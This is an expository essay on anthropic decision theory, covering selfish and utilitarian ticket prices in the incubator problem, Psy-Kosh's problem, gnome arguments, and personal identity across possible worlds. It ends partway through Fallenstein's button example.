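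"Coincide" doesn't have to mean that the two functions give exactly the same numbers. Suppose that for every world w and every policy π, the second agent's utility v is related to the first agent's utility u by

v(o(w, π)) = a × u(o(w, π)) + b(w),

where a is a positive number that stays the same in every world. The second agent's expected utility is then a times the first agent's, plus the average of b(w) over all the worlds. That average is the same for every policy, so the two agents rank the policies in the same order. The added constant b(w) can differ from world to world, because no policy changes a world's prior probability. The earlier rule, that b has to be the same everywhere, is stricter than we need for choosing a policy. The factor a still can't vary between worlds.

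The zero in the definition of IF is therefore arbitrary here. If we replace it with another constant K, both buying and refusing gain ¼K, and the highest price for IT is still 4/5. The constant would matter if the agent's choice could affect whether she exists.

Two agents can also have the same highest price without meeting the coincidence condition. Selfish people and total utilitarians both pay up to 2/3, but no single factor turns S into T, because T is twice S in the tails world and equal to S in the heads world with a person in B. Their prices match because the machine treats the two cells alike, so $B and $C have the same expected value, which makes the expected value of T twice that of S.

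We can break the symmetry by letting the machine choose cell B with probability q when the coin lands heads. For a selfish person who knows she is in cell B, buying at price x is worth ½(1 − x) − ½qx in advance, so her highest price is 1/(1 + q), which is about 0.56 when q is 0.8 and 1/2 when q is 1. The total utilitarian's highest price is 2/3 for every q, so a selfish person can't use it in general.

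Another advantage of T and A is that swapping the two cells doesn't change them, so every gnome and every human has the same goal and we can treat them all as one decision maker. Swapping the cells does change IT, because the gnome in each cell stops caring when that cell is empty. Strict UDT doesn't cover two agents with different goals. A comment in the discussion *Actually… how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?* describes it as a theory about different possible states of the same agent. To get 4/5 for the submissive gnomes, lackofcheese relied on the weaker assumption that two gnomes in symmetrical positions will give the same advice. The selfish case doesn't need this assumption, because the advice given in cell C doesn't affect $B.

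### Is indexical utilitarianism a mistake or a preference?

Armstrong at first saw no difference between T and IT, and thought a total utilitarian wouldn't mind exchanging one for the other. She ought to mind, because after the exchange she would buy tickets at 75 cents and lower the expected total by 12.5 cents.

Beluga regarded indexical total utilitarianism (IT) as a mistake in reasoning rather than something a person might really value, because it counts the second buyer twice. When the gnome sees a person, it doubles the odds of tails because there are twice as many people in the tails world. It then doubles the gain in the tails world for the same reason. But lackofcheese thought IT was a possible preference like any other, and that 4/5 was the right price for anyone who had it.

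These views are compatible. A price of 4/5 is a mistake for an agent who cares about people's money in every world, but correct for one who cares about it only in worlds where she exists. An ordinary total utilitarian who updates on her own existence and accounts for the link between the decisions will behave as if her utility function were IT, because discarding the worlds without her has the same effect on her choices as applying the operator I to her utility function. An agent who never discards worlds can have either function, so she needs to know which one she has.

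### Psy-Kosh's problem

The same reversal can happen when there is no doubt about who exists. The standard example is known on LessWrong as Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem, after the user who came up with it. Ten people all want a charity to receive as much money as possible. They go into separate rooms, and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, one of the ten, chosen at random, becomes a "decider". If it lands tails, nine of them do. Each person learns only whether she is a decider herself. Every decider then has to answer "yea" or "nay", and the charity receives the following amounts:

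| Coin | All deciders answer "yea" | All deciders answer "nay" |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, one decider | $100 | $700 |
| Tails, nine deciders | $1,000 | $700 |

If the deciders disagree, the charity gets nothing. We assume that they all reason alike and give the same answer.

If the ten could agree on a policy beforehand, they would choose "nay". It guarantees $700, whereas "yea" has an expected value of ½ × $100 + ½ × $1,000 = $550.

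Suppose you learn that you are a decider. This was nine times as likely if the coin landed tails, so the probability of tails rises to 0.9. "Yea" now seems to be worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, which is more than the $700 from "nay". So it seems that everyone should agree on "nay" in advance, and that anyone who then learns they are a decider should switch to "yea".

It helps to go back to the prior and separate the cases where you are a decider from those where you aren't:

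| Case | Prior probability | "Yea" | "Nay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails, you are a decider | 0.45 | $1,000 | $700 |
| Heads, you are a decider | 0.05 | $100 | $700 |
| Tails, you are not a decider | 0.05 | $1,000 | $700 |
| Heads, you are not a decider | 0.45 | $100 | $700 |

The first two cases contribute $455 to the expected value of "yea" and $350 to that of "nay". If we divide both by ½, the probability of being a decider, we get the $910 and $700 from the updated calculation. The last two cases contribute $95 to "yea" and $350 to "nay". The totals for all four cases are again $550 and $700.

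Saying "yea" is therefore the best policy for someone who cares about the charity only when she is a decider. Such a preference is the counterpart of IT, with being a decider in place of existing. Someone who cares about the charity in every case should say "nay". Armstrong discussed a version in which people who aren't deciders get nothing out of the donation, perhaps because they never see the photographs of the grateful children. Each person's expected value is then 455 if her policy is to say "yea" when she is a decider, and 350 if it is to say "nay".

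The probability of 0.9 is correct. If all ten people use their own status to guess how the coin landed, nine of them will be right. But when it lands heads, the one person who guesses wrong is the only decider, so the deciders as a group are wrong half the time.

Some readers suggested that a decider should update but count only her share of the result. If there are nine deciders, each is responsible for a ninth of the donation. "Yea" is worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110, and "nay" is worth 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140, so "nay" is better. In the incubator, the same method lowers the total utilitarian's price from 4/5 back to 2/3.

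Dividing the credit works because it cancels the update. Learning that you are a decider multiplies the odds of tails by nine, and sharing the credit among nine people divides the value of the result by nine. lackofcheese objected that decision theory is about achieving goals, and it isn't obvious why an agent should care about her share of the responsibility. Keeping the excluded cases gives the same answer without an extra rule.

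It still needs some justification, since a decider knows that she is a decider. lackofcheese admitted that this was hard to explain and gave an argument about choosing how to decide. If you ignore linked decisions in the cases your observations have excluded, people who reason like you will ignore them too. Some of those people will be deciders when you aren't, and you want them to say "nay". This should persuade someone who expects to face many such problems, or who thinks of her way of reasoning as shared with others. A person who cares only about the case in front of her, and is sure it is the last one, could still prefer an expected $910 to $700.

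Psy-Kosh's problem gives another test of Armstrong's equivalence if the organiser pays the full amount to each decider instead of donating it. Beforehand, "yea" is worth $455 to a selfish person and "nay" is worth $350. An average utilitarian averages over all ten people, so she values "yea" at ½ × ($100 + 9 × $1,000)/10 = $455 and "nay" at ½ × ($700 + 9 × $700)/10 = $350. The two agree, as they did in the incubator with two permanent people, because the size of the population doesn't depend on the coin.

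### Changing the gnome in the empty cell

Armstrong's best objection to the gnome argument was that one can change the recommended price by changing only the gnome who never meets a human. He suggested making the gnome in the empty cell hate the person in the other cell. Before the toss, each gnome has a probability of ¼ of losing x with its own person and a probability of ¼ of enjoying someone else's loss of x. These cancel out, which leaves

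½(1 − x) − ¼x + ¼x = ½ − ½x,

and the gnome recommends buying at any price below 1. He later suggested a gnome that adopts the goals of the closest human. If its own cell is empty, it takes on the selfish goals of the person next door. Its expected utility is

½(1 − x) − ¼x − ¼x = ½ − x,

so it recommends paying no more than 1/2.

One formula covers all these gnomes. Let k be the weight that a gnome in an empty cell puts on the other person's money. Buying is then worth ½ − ¾x − ¼kx, and the highest price is 2/(3 + k).

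| Gnome in the empty cell | k | Recommended highest price |
|---|---|---|
| Hates the other person | −1 | 1 |
| Doesn't care | 0 | 2/3 |
| Adopts the closest person's goals | 1 | 1/2 |

Each of these gnomes agrees completely with the selfish person in its cell whenever there is one. Armstrong concluded that 2/3 was probably an artefact of the number of gnomes and their preferences.

The example shows that agreement in the worlds where a person exists isn't enough to determine which gnome she should follow. By the coincidence condition, a selfish person should follow the gnome whose preferences also match hers in the world where she doesn't exist. If she doesn't care what happens there, k has to be zero and her price is 2/3. Armstrong thought that the closest-human gnome also satisfied the condition. lackofcheese disagreed, because the person in cell B is indifferent to what happens in a world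 without her and that gnome isn't. The disagreement is now about what selfishness involves, because someone who regards the person in the other cell as another version of herself could reasonably choose k = 1.

Armstrong also considered removing the gnome from the empty cell, so that the coin determines how many gnomes there are. He said each gnome would then recommend 1/2. Beluga answered that such gnomes are in exactly the same position as the humans, since they too exist only because of how the coin landed. We can't learn anything from their advice that we couldn't learn by thinking about the humans directly.

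The hating gnome led Beluga to change the original argument. In the repaired version, a selfish person should follow the advice that a gnome would have committed itself to if

- the gnome's utility function agrees with hers, given that she exists, and
- the gnome's utility is constant, given that she doesn't exist.

This rules out both of Armstrong's gnomes and keeps the indifferent one. For utilitarians, Beluga used a separate rule, which requires the gnome to have the same utility function as the person. It is needed because a total utilitarian who used the selfish rule would follow a gnome with the function IT and pay up to 4/5.

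Both rules follow from the coincidence condition. A selfish person's utility is constant in worlds where she doesn't exist, so a gnome that coincides with her must also have constant utility there. A total utilitarian's utility varies across those worlds, so her gnome's utility must vary in the same way.

Armstrong eventually accepted the argument for 2/3 and pointed out that it no longer needed the gnomes, because the person can do the calculation herself once she has decided how much she values the world in which she doesn't exist. He then argued that a selfish person may value that world in more than one way.

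### Selfishness as half hatred

Armstrong had another argument for 1/2, and the two operators show where it depends on the missing world. He treated selfishness as an even mixture of total utilitarianism and hatred. A hater's utility is her own money minus the other person's, or H = $B − $C. Adding this to T gives 2 × $B, and half of that is S. Armstrong's claim then seems to follow, because a total utilitarian pays up to 2/3 and a hater should pay nothing, so a selfish person's price should be lower than the total utilitarian's.

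To get exactly ½, we must assume that buying costs the hater x whenever the coin lands heads, whoever the machine creates. In the tails world, her gain and the other person's gain cancel. Buying is then worth −½x to the hater, and the average of this and the total utilitarian's 1 − 1.5x is ½ − x.

But a hater with the function H gains x in the world where only the other cell has a person in it, because she is glad of that person's loss. This cancels the −x from the world where she is alone, and buying has an expected utility of zero whatever the price. Averaging zero with 1 − 1.5x gives ½ − ¾x, so the selfish person's price is again 2/3.

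We could instead let the hatred apply only in worlds where the hater exists, which lackofcheese thought was closer to jealousy. Her utility function is then IH, and buying is worth −¼x to her, so she refuses to pay anything. To get twice the selfish function, we now have to add IH to IT rather than to T. Buying is worth 1 − 1.25x to someone with IT, so she pays up to 4/5. The average of −¼x and 1 − 1.25x is again ½ − ¾x.

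Beluga claimed that three statements can't all be true, however one defines the terms: a total utilitarian pays up to 2/3, a hater pays nothing, and selfishness is a mixture of the two. Armstrong's figure of 1/2 requires a hater who counts a stranger's loss as her own whenever she doesn't exist. Mixing her utility function with T gives the same preferences as the closest-human gnome's.

### Why only some worlds count

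The coincidence condition allows two agents to disagree about any world that the decision doesn't affect, since such a world adds the same utility to every option. For example, there might also be a small chance that the machine breaks down before the toss and nobody is ever created. Even if the gnome thinks this would be wonderful and the human thinks it would be terrible, they can still follow each other's advice about tickets, because no tickets are on sale in that world.

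Beluga's repaired condition is slightly too strict because it requires the gnome's utility to be the same in all the worlds without the person. The decision only needs to leave the gnome's utility unchanged within each of those worlds.

As lackofcheese pointed out, agents can usually ignore the worlds that their observations exclude, because they would normally have observed something different in those worlds, and a policy can give a different answer for each observation. If the people in the cells could see how the coin had landed, they would refuse after heads and buy after tails at any price below 1. Those with T and those with IT would then behave alike. The incubator is unusual because the person in C sees exactly what the person in B would have seen.

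We can also keep everyone ignorant but remove the link between the gnomes' decisions. Suppose the recommendation of the gnome in B affects only the ticket in cell B, and the gnome in C decides independently. The gnome in B can still gain 1 − x for its own person in the tails world, or lose x in the heads world where that person is alone, but its recommendation has no effect in the world where B is empty. Under both T and IT, buying is worth ½(1 − x) − ¼x, so the highest acceptable price is now 2/3. Under both A and IA, buying is worth ¼(1 − x) − ¼x, because the average halves a gain that only one of two people receives, so the highest acceptable price is 1/2. The plain functions and their indexicalised versions still assign different values to the person in C losing x when B is empty, but this difference can change the price only if the decision in B also determines what the person in C does.

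## Which individual in another possible world counts as the same agent?

A selfish person pays up to 2/3 if her utility is $B. This utility treats whoever is in cell B after heads and whoever is there after tails as the same person. Beluga, who had argued for 2/3, later played devil's advocate and imagined an egoist who rejects treating them as the same. The egoist cares about the money in cell B only if she owns it. Had the coin landed the other way, someone might still have woken up in her cell, but she feels no closer to that person than to whoever is in cell C.

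The same egoist would pay in the counterfactual mugging, because the person who loses $100 and the person who wins $10,000 are both continuations of one person who existed before the coin toss. The people in the incubator share no earlier self, so the egoist concludes that she should bet like an average utilitarian and pay no more than 1/2.

But the objection doesn't lead to 1/2 by itself. Suppose that each possible person belongs to only one world. Call the person created after heads H and the two created after tails T1 and T2. H can only lose money, so it is in her interest to refuse at any price, while T1 and T2 can only win and should buy at any price below $1. As lackofcheese replied, someone who doesn't know how the coin landed still has to decide how much to care about each of the people she might be. If the person in the cell counts all three equally, her calculation is the same as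 a total utilitarian's and her highest price is 2/3. If she counts T1 and T2 together only as much as H, it is the same as an average utilitarian's and her highest price is 1/2.

### Two candidates in one world

lackofcheese thought $B was the only sensible utility function for a person who knows she is in cell B, because each world then contains at most one person who could be her. If she doesn't know her cell, the tails world contains two people who could be her. She can add their winnings, as a total utilitarian would, and pay up to 2/3, or average them, as an average utilitarian would, and pay up to 1/2. Either way she is still selfish, because she stops caring about the other person as soon as she learns which one she is. If she learns she is in cell B, her utility becomes $B and she pays up to 2/3.

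Armstrong gave an example in favour of averaging. Suppose you are an upload, a mind running on a computer, and n computers will run exactly the same experience of you eating a chocolate bar and then stubbing your toe. Should you pay to raise n while you eat and lower it while your toe hurts, although you will never notice any difference? If not, you seem to be averaging over your copies. lackofcheese would pay for more copies if they were distinguishable, but found the case of indistinguishable copies harder.

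### The cell label

Averaging has an odd consequence. Suppose the ticket costs 60 cents. An averaging agent who doesn't know her cell values buying at 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.10, so she refuses. If she then learns that she is in cell B, buying is worth 0.5 − 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.05, so she buys. She would also buy if she learned instead that she was in cell C.

Hearing either label raises her highest price for the ticket from 1/2 to 2/3, even though the cell doesn't affect what the ticket pays and she already knew she was in one of the two. She would pay up to 10 cents to stop everyone from hearing their labels, because she expects that they would all buy after hearing them, and by her present values this is 10 cents worse than refusing. The adding agent's highest price is 2/3 with or without a label.

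Armstrong replied that the averaging agent changes her mind only because she falls back on naive causal reasoning once she hears the label, and that an updateless agent would stick to the policy she chose beforehand and pay no more than 1/2. lackofcheese was unconvinced, because the agent in the counterfactual mugging accepts a loss in one world for a larger gain in another. Here she turns down a ticket that she wants as the person in cell B and would also have wanted as the person in cell C.

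Armstrong also thought one could construct a similar puzzle for an adding agent by letting the ticket pay out only to the other person. If both buy after tails, each pays x and receives the other's dollar, so the adding agent pays up to 2/3 before she knows her cell. Once she knows that she is in cell B, a causal reasoner would refuse at any price, because her own purchase costs her x and never brings her anything. But if she takes into account that the other person will decide as she does, buying is still worth ½(1 − x) − ¼x to her, so her highest price remains 2/3.

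So causal reasoning explains the adding agent's puzzle but not the averaging agent's, which comes from her utility function. Someone with an even chance of being in either cell expects half of $B + $C in every world, and since the factor ½ is the same everywhere, she ranks policies as the adding agent does. The averaging agent halves the sum in the tails world, where there are two people, but not in the heads worlds, and this changes her ranking. Armstrong eventually reached a similar diagnosis, saying that this function seemed to mix utility with probability and doubting that it was a valid utility function.

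### Selfishness as an incomplete description

Another defense of 1/2 doesn't involve averaging over the people one might be. After accepting the argument for 2/3, Armstrong noticed that it depended on giving the two people different names. A person called Jack can say that he doesn't care about worlds without Jack, but the people in the original problem are exact copies, and the names are only labels. A selfish person could therefore say that in the heads world either she or a perfect copy of her exists, and that she sees no real difference between the two. Armstrong asked whether we would treat a friend differently if we learned that the friend was a perfect copy and the original had never existed.

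In the terms of Armstrong's 2017 paper, a physically selfish Snow White assigns zero utility to the world with only Beauty. A psychologically selfish Snow White assigns it −x, because she values whoever exists there as she would value herself. In the tails world, both care only about Snow White's own money. The physically selfish Snow White would pay at most 2/3, and the psychologically selfish one at most 1/2.

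The psychologically selfish agent also avoids the puzzle about labels. When she learns that she is Snow White, she still counts Beauty's loss in the world where Beauty is alone, so she pays no more than 1/2 both before and after she learns this. lackofcheese accepted that the puzzle counted only against averaging over candidates, though he disagreed with this way of reaching 1/2 too.

Armstrong thought it was pointless to argue about which agent is really selfish. In ordinary life, a selfish person cares about one future person, who is connected to her by a single line of gradual change. This determines how she ranks worlds in which nobody copies her. The two utility functions agree on those worlds but extend the same partial function differently to worlds where copying happens. He compared "selfish agent" to "featherless biped", a partial description that people mistake for a definition.

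Every view of personal identity gives such an extension, in which the utility function values only the people that the view counts as you. A psychological view counts whoever inherits your memories and other mental features, while a somatic view counts whoever has your body. On a non-branching view, a person with exactly one future copy survives as that copy, but a person with two future copies doesn't survive. A utility function can represent even this last view, which Armstrong found slightly ridiculous.

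Identity can also come in degrees. Suppose Snow White gives Beauty's money a weight of k in the world where Beauty is alone. This is the same k as in the formula for the gnome in an empty cell, so Snow White's highest price is 2/(3 + k). If k is ½, she pays up to 4/7, or about 57 cents.

Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, shows one way to get such weights for the stages of a single life. He supposes that a person is psychologically connected to each of her later stages to some degree between 0 and 1. A later stage counts as her "prudential counterpart" if that degree exceeds some threshold, but the threshold is indeterminate. If every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely, a stage connected to degree 0.3 has a 30% chance of counting, so its welfare gets a weight of 0.3. To apply this to the incubator, we would have to decide whether Snow White is connected to an exact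 copy with whom she shares no past. If a perfect match is enough, k is 1, but if the connection has to be causal, k is 0 and the price is 2/3.

Some old puzzles about identity also become less troubling if we ask whom an agent values. Armstrong discussed a student who pays a library fine, becomes a lawyer who remembers the fine, and then becomes an old woman who remembers her career but nothing from her youth. If memory determines identity, the student is the lawyer and the lawyer is the old woman, but the old woman isn't the student. This is a contradiction, because identity is transitive. But there is no contradiction if the student values all three while the old woman values only herself and the lawyer.

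### Does this solve the problem?

Armstrong's proposal shows that a selfish person can have a consistent utility function over all the worlds, including those in which she doesn't exist. It also explains why two sensible people could disagree about the ticket without either miscalculating. An engineer building an agent could pick one of the functions.

The proposal is less helpful to someone who is already selfish and wants to know what to pay. Armstrong says in a footnote that we should infer identity from preferences, not the other way round. But a selfish person who has never thought about copies may have no preference to consult. She will probably ask whether the person in the other world would be her, which is the question the proposal was meant to replace.

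lackofcheese agreed that a selfish agent needs a utility function over all possible worlds, and described the general method as labelling individuals in each world "me" or "not me" and working out utilities from the labels. That leaves open what to do when two people resemble the agent equally well, or when nobody does. lackofcheese also asked why someone would value a person who resembles her only in worlds where she herself is missing. If resemblance matters, it should presumably matter when they both exist. Armstrong answered that there is no "should" about it, since this is just a possible set of values. He compared it to the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea of a closest continuer, on which you are whichever later person continues you best, so that someone can lose that position when a better candidate appears.

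The physical version is also incomplete, because physical continuity connects bodies only within the same world. We therefore can't use it to determine whether the person alone in the heads world is Snow White. Armstrong avoids this problem by stipulating that the machine creates one or the other. We still need an account of identity between worlds to say what would make the stipulation true.

### The same person in two worlds

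On the simplest account, which philosophers call transworld identity, the same individual exists in several possible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transworld Identity* describes the philosopher Saul Kripke's argument that we don't need a test to find someone in another world. On his view, we simply stipulate that we are talking about a world in which, for example, Richard Nixon did something else, so we don't have to identify him there by features such as his hair.

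But we can't stipulate just anything. Kripke argued that a person couldn't have had different parents. The people in the incubator have no parents, but one might say that each of them had to come from the particular matter the machine used. If each cell has its own supply of matter, the person the machine makes in cell B after heads could be the same person it makes there after tails. This would support writing selfish utility as $B.

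Strict identity rules out adding and averaging over several selves, since two different people in one world can't both be identical to Snow White. The only unknown is the probability q that the person created after heads would be her. If she is certain to exist after tails, the most she should pay is 1/(1 + q), as it was when the machine chose her cell with probability q. If q is ½, that price is 2/3. If she would exist whichever way the coin landed, q is 1 and the price is 1/2. If heads always produces someone new, q is 0 and she should buy at any price below $1.

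Strict identity is hard to combine with the idea that what people are like determines who they are. An argument by Graeme Forbes about an oak tree, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has nearly the same structure as the incubator. Suppose the tree could have been slightly different in either of two ways. Another world may then contain two trees, one exactly like each version. At most one of them can be the original tree, although each is just like a tree that would have been the original if it had grown alone. Forbes avoids this result by making the tree's acorn part of what makes it that tree. Similarly, if Snow White could have been either the person alone in B or the person alone in C, at most one of the two people in the tails world is her, and we can't tell which from their appearance and memories.

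Philosophers also dispute whether "only Beauty exists" and "only Snow White exists" are different possibilities. If Beauty and Snow White are exact duplicates in identical cells, these heads worlds differ only in who is there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Haecceitism* (2015) illustrates the dispute with a history just like the actual one, except that you don't exist and someone called Double has all your qualities. Haecceitists accept this as a real possibility, and anti-haecceitists don't.

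For an anti-haecceitist, the two heads rows in Snow White's table become a single row with probability ½, so she can no longer assign −x to one and zero to the other. If she gives this row −x, she pays up to 1/2. If she gives it −x/2, she pays up to 2/3. The smaller loss could represent an even chance that the person is her, but an anti-haecceitist doesn't believe there is any fact about whether the person is her.

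### Counterparts

According to David Lewis's counterpart theory, each individual exists in only one world but may have counterparts in others, who resemble it in the relevant respects. George Eliot could have been a scientist because some other world contains a scientist who is enough like her. To say that she doesn't exist in a world is to say that nobody there is enough like her to be her counterpart.

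This suits Armstrong's proposal, because resemblance depends on which respects we choose to compare. In *Counterparts of Persons and Their Bodies*, Lewis holds that a person is identical to her body, although it seems possible for people to switch bodies. He reconciles these by allowing several counterpart relations, so that an individual can have one set of counterparts as a person and another as a body. A physically selfish agent and a psychologically selfish agent could likewise agree on every fact about every world but use different counterpart relations to decide whose money counts.

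An individual can also have more than one counterpart in the same world. Lewis uses this to account for possibilities that seem to differ only in who is who. Each of two twins can be a counterpart of the other, so our own world can represent the possibility that they had swapped places. He calls this "haecceitism on the cheap", because it adds possibilities without adding worlds. One heads world could then represent both the possibility that Beauty is alone and the possibility that Snow White is. The expected utility formula would have to sum over possibilities instead of worlds, with probability ¼ for each of these two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boris Kment argues that Lewis's view can't deal adequately with chances.

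When a world contains several counterparts of the agent, the agent again has to decide whether to add or average what they get. Counterpart theory identifies the candidates but has no rule for combining their outcomes.

### When the matching changes the ranking

Resemblance causes another difficulty, because it isn't transitive. In the example from Thomas, the biblical Methuselah at 101 is a prudential counterpart of Methuselah at 100, and the same holds for each later year, but Methuselah at 900 isn't a counterpart of Methuselah at 100. The same can happen between worlds. Suppose there are three equally likely worlds with one person in each, called Ann, Bea and Cat. Bea resembles both of the others closely enough to be their counterpart, but Ann and Cat don't resemble each other enough. All three face a linked decision about a bet:

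| World | Result of accepting | Does it count for Ann? | Does it count for Bea? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's | −3 | Yes | Yes |
| Bea's | +1 | Yes | Yes |
| Cat's | +4 | No | Yes |
| **Expected utility of accepting** | | −2/3 | +2/3 |

Ann and Bea each regard the other as a version of herself, but Ann should want everyone to refuse the bet and Bea should want everyone to accept it. Their utility functions differ over Cat's world, which their shared decision affects, so they don't meet the coincidence condition.

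Jonsson (2021) argues in *Infinite Utility* that similarity is the wrong kind of relation for deciding whose welfare can stand in for whose, because the relation must be transitive. If it makes no moral difference whether we consider person p or q, or q or r, it can't make a difference whether we consider p or r. A relation that is transitive, symmetric, and holds between each person and herself sorts all possible people into separate groups. If selfish agents in the same group value the welfare of exactly the people in that group, and combine it in the same way, they have the same utility function.

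Jonsson's own groups consist of the people born at the same time in different futures. The morally relevant individual is then "the person born at time t", whoever that turns out to be. The reason for this grouping is that almost any policy changes who will be born in later centuries, and that shouldn't make us care less about how well those people live. Similarly, a clinic that can treat one patient a day has a duty to Monday's patient before it knows who that will be.

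"The person in cell B" works in the same way and gives a consistent counterpart relation. But Jonsson is defending an impartial attitude to future people. Beluga's egoist can accept that a clinic should care about whoever turns up on Monday and still ask why she should care about whoever turns up in her cell.

Jonsson considers worlds with infinitely many people, where the way we match people across worlds can make a difference even to an impartial observer. He applies an argument by the philosopher Amanda Askell to a clinic that treats one patient a day forever. One treatment cures 90% of the patients and the other cures 10%, so the world with the better treatment seems better. But both worlds contain infinitely many cured patients and infinitely many uncured ones. We can therefore rearrange the patients from the 90% world into the pattern of the 10% world so that everyone who was cured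 before is still cured and one more person is too. Matched person by person, the 10% pattern is now better. This reversal doesn't arise if we match patients by the day of their treatment, because a patient who moves to another day is then compared with whoever is treated on that day in the other world.

If the population is finite, a total utilitarian doesn't need to identify the same individual across possible worlds, because the sum of everyone's welfare is the same however we match them. A selfish agent has this problem even when the other world contains only two people, since her utility depends on which of them, if any, we match with her.

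The matching can also depend on which outcomes we are comparing. Thomas constructs such a theory for choices about whom to create. To compare two outcomes, he matches everyone who exists in both with themselves, then pairs as many of the others as possible across the two outcomes. An outcome's value is the total welfare of its matched people, averaged over all the possible ways of pairing. A special rule applies when the people who exist in only one outcome have negative total welfare. In his example, God can create Adam alone, Adam and Eve, or Adam and Steve. Steve would have a welfare of 10, and Adam and Eve would have neutral lives, with a welfare of 0.

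Compared with Adam alone, the outcome with Adam and Steve has a value of 0, because Steve has no partner. Compared with Adam and Eve, it has a value of 10, because Steve is paired with Eve. Thomas finds the theory a bit too ad hoc to be satisfactory, though it gives plausible answers in many cases. An updateless agent couldn't use these values as they stand, because expected utility requires one number for each outcome that doesn't depend on the alternatives. She has to decide who counts as her in every world before comparing policies. Even if another agent's decision is linked to hers, the two can disagree about the best policy unless they have decided this in the same way.

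## What utility should a world get when the agent's choice affects whether it exists?

In the incubator thought experiment, no decision about the ticket can change who exists, so a selfish Snow White could assign any constant utility to the world where she doesn't exist. The constant matters when a policy can change the agent's chance of existing.

### When the constant cancels

Suppose an agent who follows policy π exists with probability p(π). Let u(π) be her average utility over the worlds where she then exists, and let c be the utility she gives to a world without her. The expected utility of the policy is

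EU(π) = p(π)u(π) + (1 − p(π))c = c + p(π)(u(π) − c).

If p is the same for every policy, c adds the same amount to each of them, and the best policy is the one with the highest u(π). If p varies, c can change which policy is best. Here is an example with a cautious policy and a bold one:

| Policy | Chance that she exists | Average utility if she exists | Expected utility if c = 0 | Expected utility if c = 5 |
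|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Bold | 0.5 | 16 | 8 | 10.5 |

The cautious policy is better when c is below 2.5, and the bold one is better when c is above it.

We get the same reversal if we leave c at zero and subtract 5 from the utility of every outcome that contains her. The two policies are then worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and 0.5 × 11 = 5.5. The subtraction doesn't change her ranking of those outcomes or the differences in utility between them, so nobody could detect it by asking her only about those outcomes.

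Adding a constant to the utility is harmless only if the constant doesn't depend on the policy. A bonus for existing does depend on it here, because the same world may contain the agent under one policy and not under another.

If someone also cares about other people, c varies between the worlds without her, because some are better than others. The formula still works if we replace c with her average utility over those worlds, and this average can depend on the policy.

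### Paying to stay alive

Economists deal with the same constant when they study what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. Death isn't the same as never having existed, since someone who dies has already had part of a life, but the formula is the same. Rosen (1988), in *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy*, considers a person with no heirs and no concern for others. Her utility depends on how much she can consume if she survives, and is a constant M if she dies. Only the difference between the two utilities matters, so Rosen subtracts M from both, which sets the utility of death to zero.

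M can have surprising effects. Rosen assumes that people pool their wealth and the survivors share it equally. Suppose each person puts in 2 units, and the utility of being alive is the square root of what one consumes. If everyone survives, each has a utility of √2, about 1.41, but if half die, each survivor gets 4 units and has a utility of 2.

If M, the utility of death, is 1, a 50% risk of death is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5, so a person would accept it, even though she would rather live on 2 units than die. If M is 0, the risk is worth only 1 and she turns it down. Rosen shows that such cases can arise whenever death is better than living on very little.

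Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, multiply a person's utility per year by her life expectancy. They set utility after death to zero and add a constant b to the utility of each year alive. In one version of their formula, a year of consuming C has utility b − 1/C, and she would give up bC² − C units of consumption for an additional year of life. If C is 1, raising b from 2 to 4 raises the value of that year from one unit to three. The same change would not affect how she spread her spending over a life of fixed length.

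Economists get some evidence about this constant from people's behaviour. Rosen, for example, uses the higher wages for dangerous jobs. But there is no similar market in which people pay to have been more likely to exist.

### Possible minds that never run

A decision can affect whether the agent ever existed only if something responded to the decision before she made it. In the thought experiments, this is usually a predictor that works out what she would do. The predictor may therefore be working out the choice of someone who never exists.

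Fallenstein uses the term "l-zombie", short for "logical zombie", for a possible human being whose thoughts a computer program would produce if anyone ran it, though nobody ever does. Fallenstein assumes that an l-zombie isn't conscious. There is still a fact about what the program would output, including what the l-zombie would decide in a given situation.

Fallenstein doubts that there are any l-zombies, because the universe may well be big enough to contain every possible human brain somewhere. But if there were some, saying that you have experiences and therefore exist wouldn't show that you weren't one, because an l-zombie's program would produce the same sentence.

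Fallenstein thinks you may trust this reasoning when forming beliefs, because everyone who actually has the thought "I exist" is right, and the l-zombies who would be wrong never have any thoughts. The reasoning causes problems when what an l-zombie would decide affects the real world. *SUDT* (2014), which presents Fallenstein's simplified version of updateless decision theory, uses this idea to defend paying in the counterfactual mugging. If the coin lands heads, nobody hears Omega announce tails, but Omega still acts on what someone who heard that announcement would have decided.

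In one variant, Omega tells you that it tossed its coin a million years ago and would have turned the sky green if the coin had landed the other way. Everyone has always seen a blue sky, so nobody ever had a reason to commit to paying. Fallenstein used to think that you should therefore refuse, but later decided that you should pay, because if the sky had been green, you would have been an l-zombie whose decision still mattered. You can't arrange for only the people who really exist to ignore the other world, since l-zombies reason the same way.

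Cooper and colleagues discuss a different way to think about predictions. Perhaps the predictor runs a simulation of you, in which case you can't be sure that you aren't the simulation. They apply this to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects you to leave behind a second box that contains $1,000. If you are equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, taking only the closed box is better by

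½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500,

even for someone who counts only the effects of her own act. They add that you should perhaps identify with the prediction even if the predictor doesn't literally simulate you, since it always matches what you do.

On this view, the agent is present wherever someone predicts her, so fewer worlds lack her. But she still has to assign a utility to the worlds where she is only predicted. A simulated person who takes one box gains nothing herself, so she has to care about the money someone else will receive. A selfish agent would still need to decide how much existing only as a prediction is worth to her.

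### The button

In a follow-up post, Fallenstein gave an example in which updating on one's own situation leads to a clearly bad choice. We can replace the original harm with a loss of $1.

You wake up in the year 2100. Omega hands you a button and explains that humanity has either survived or been wiped out, with equal prior probability. Pressing the button costs you $1 and does nothing else. Omega has also predicted whether you would press it. It gives you the button only if

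- humanity has survived and Omega predicted that you would press, or
- humanity has been wiped out and Omega predicted that you would not press.

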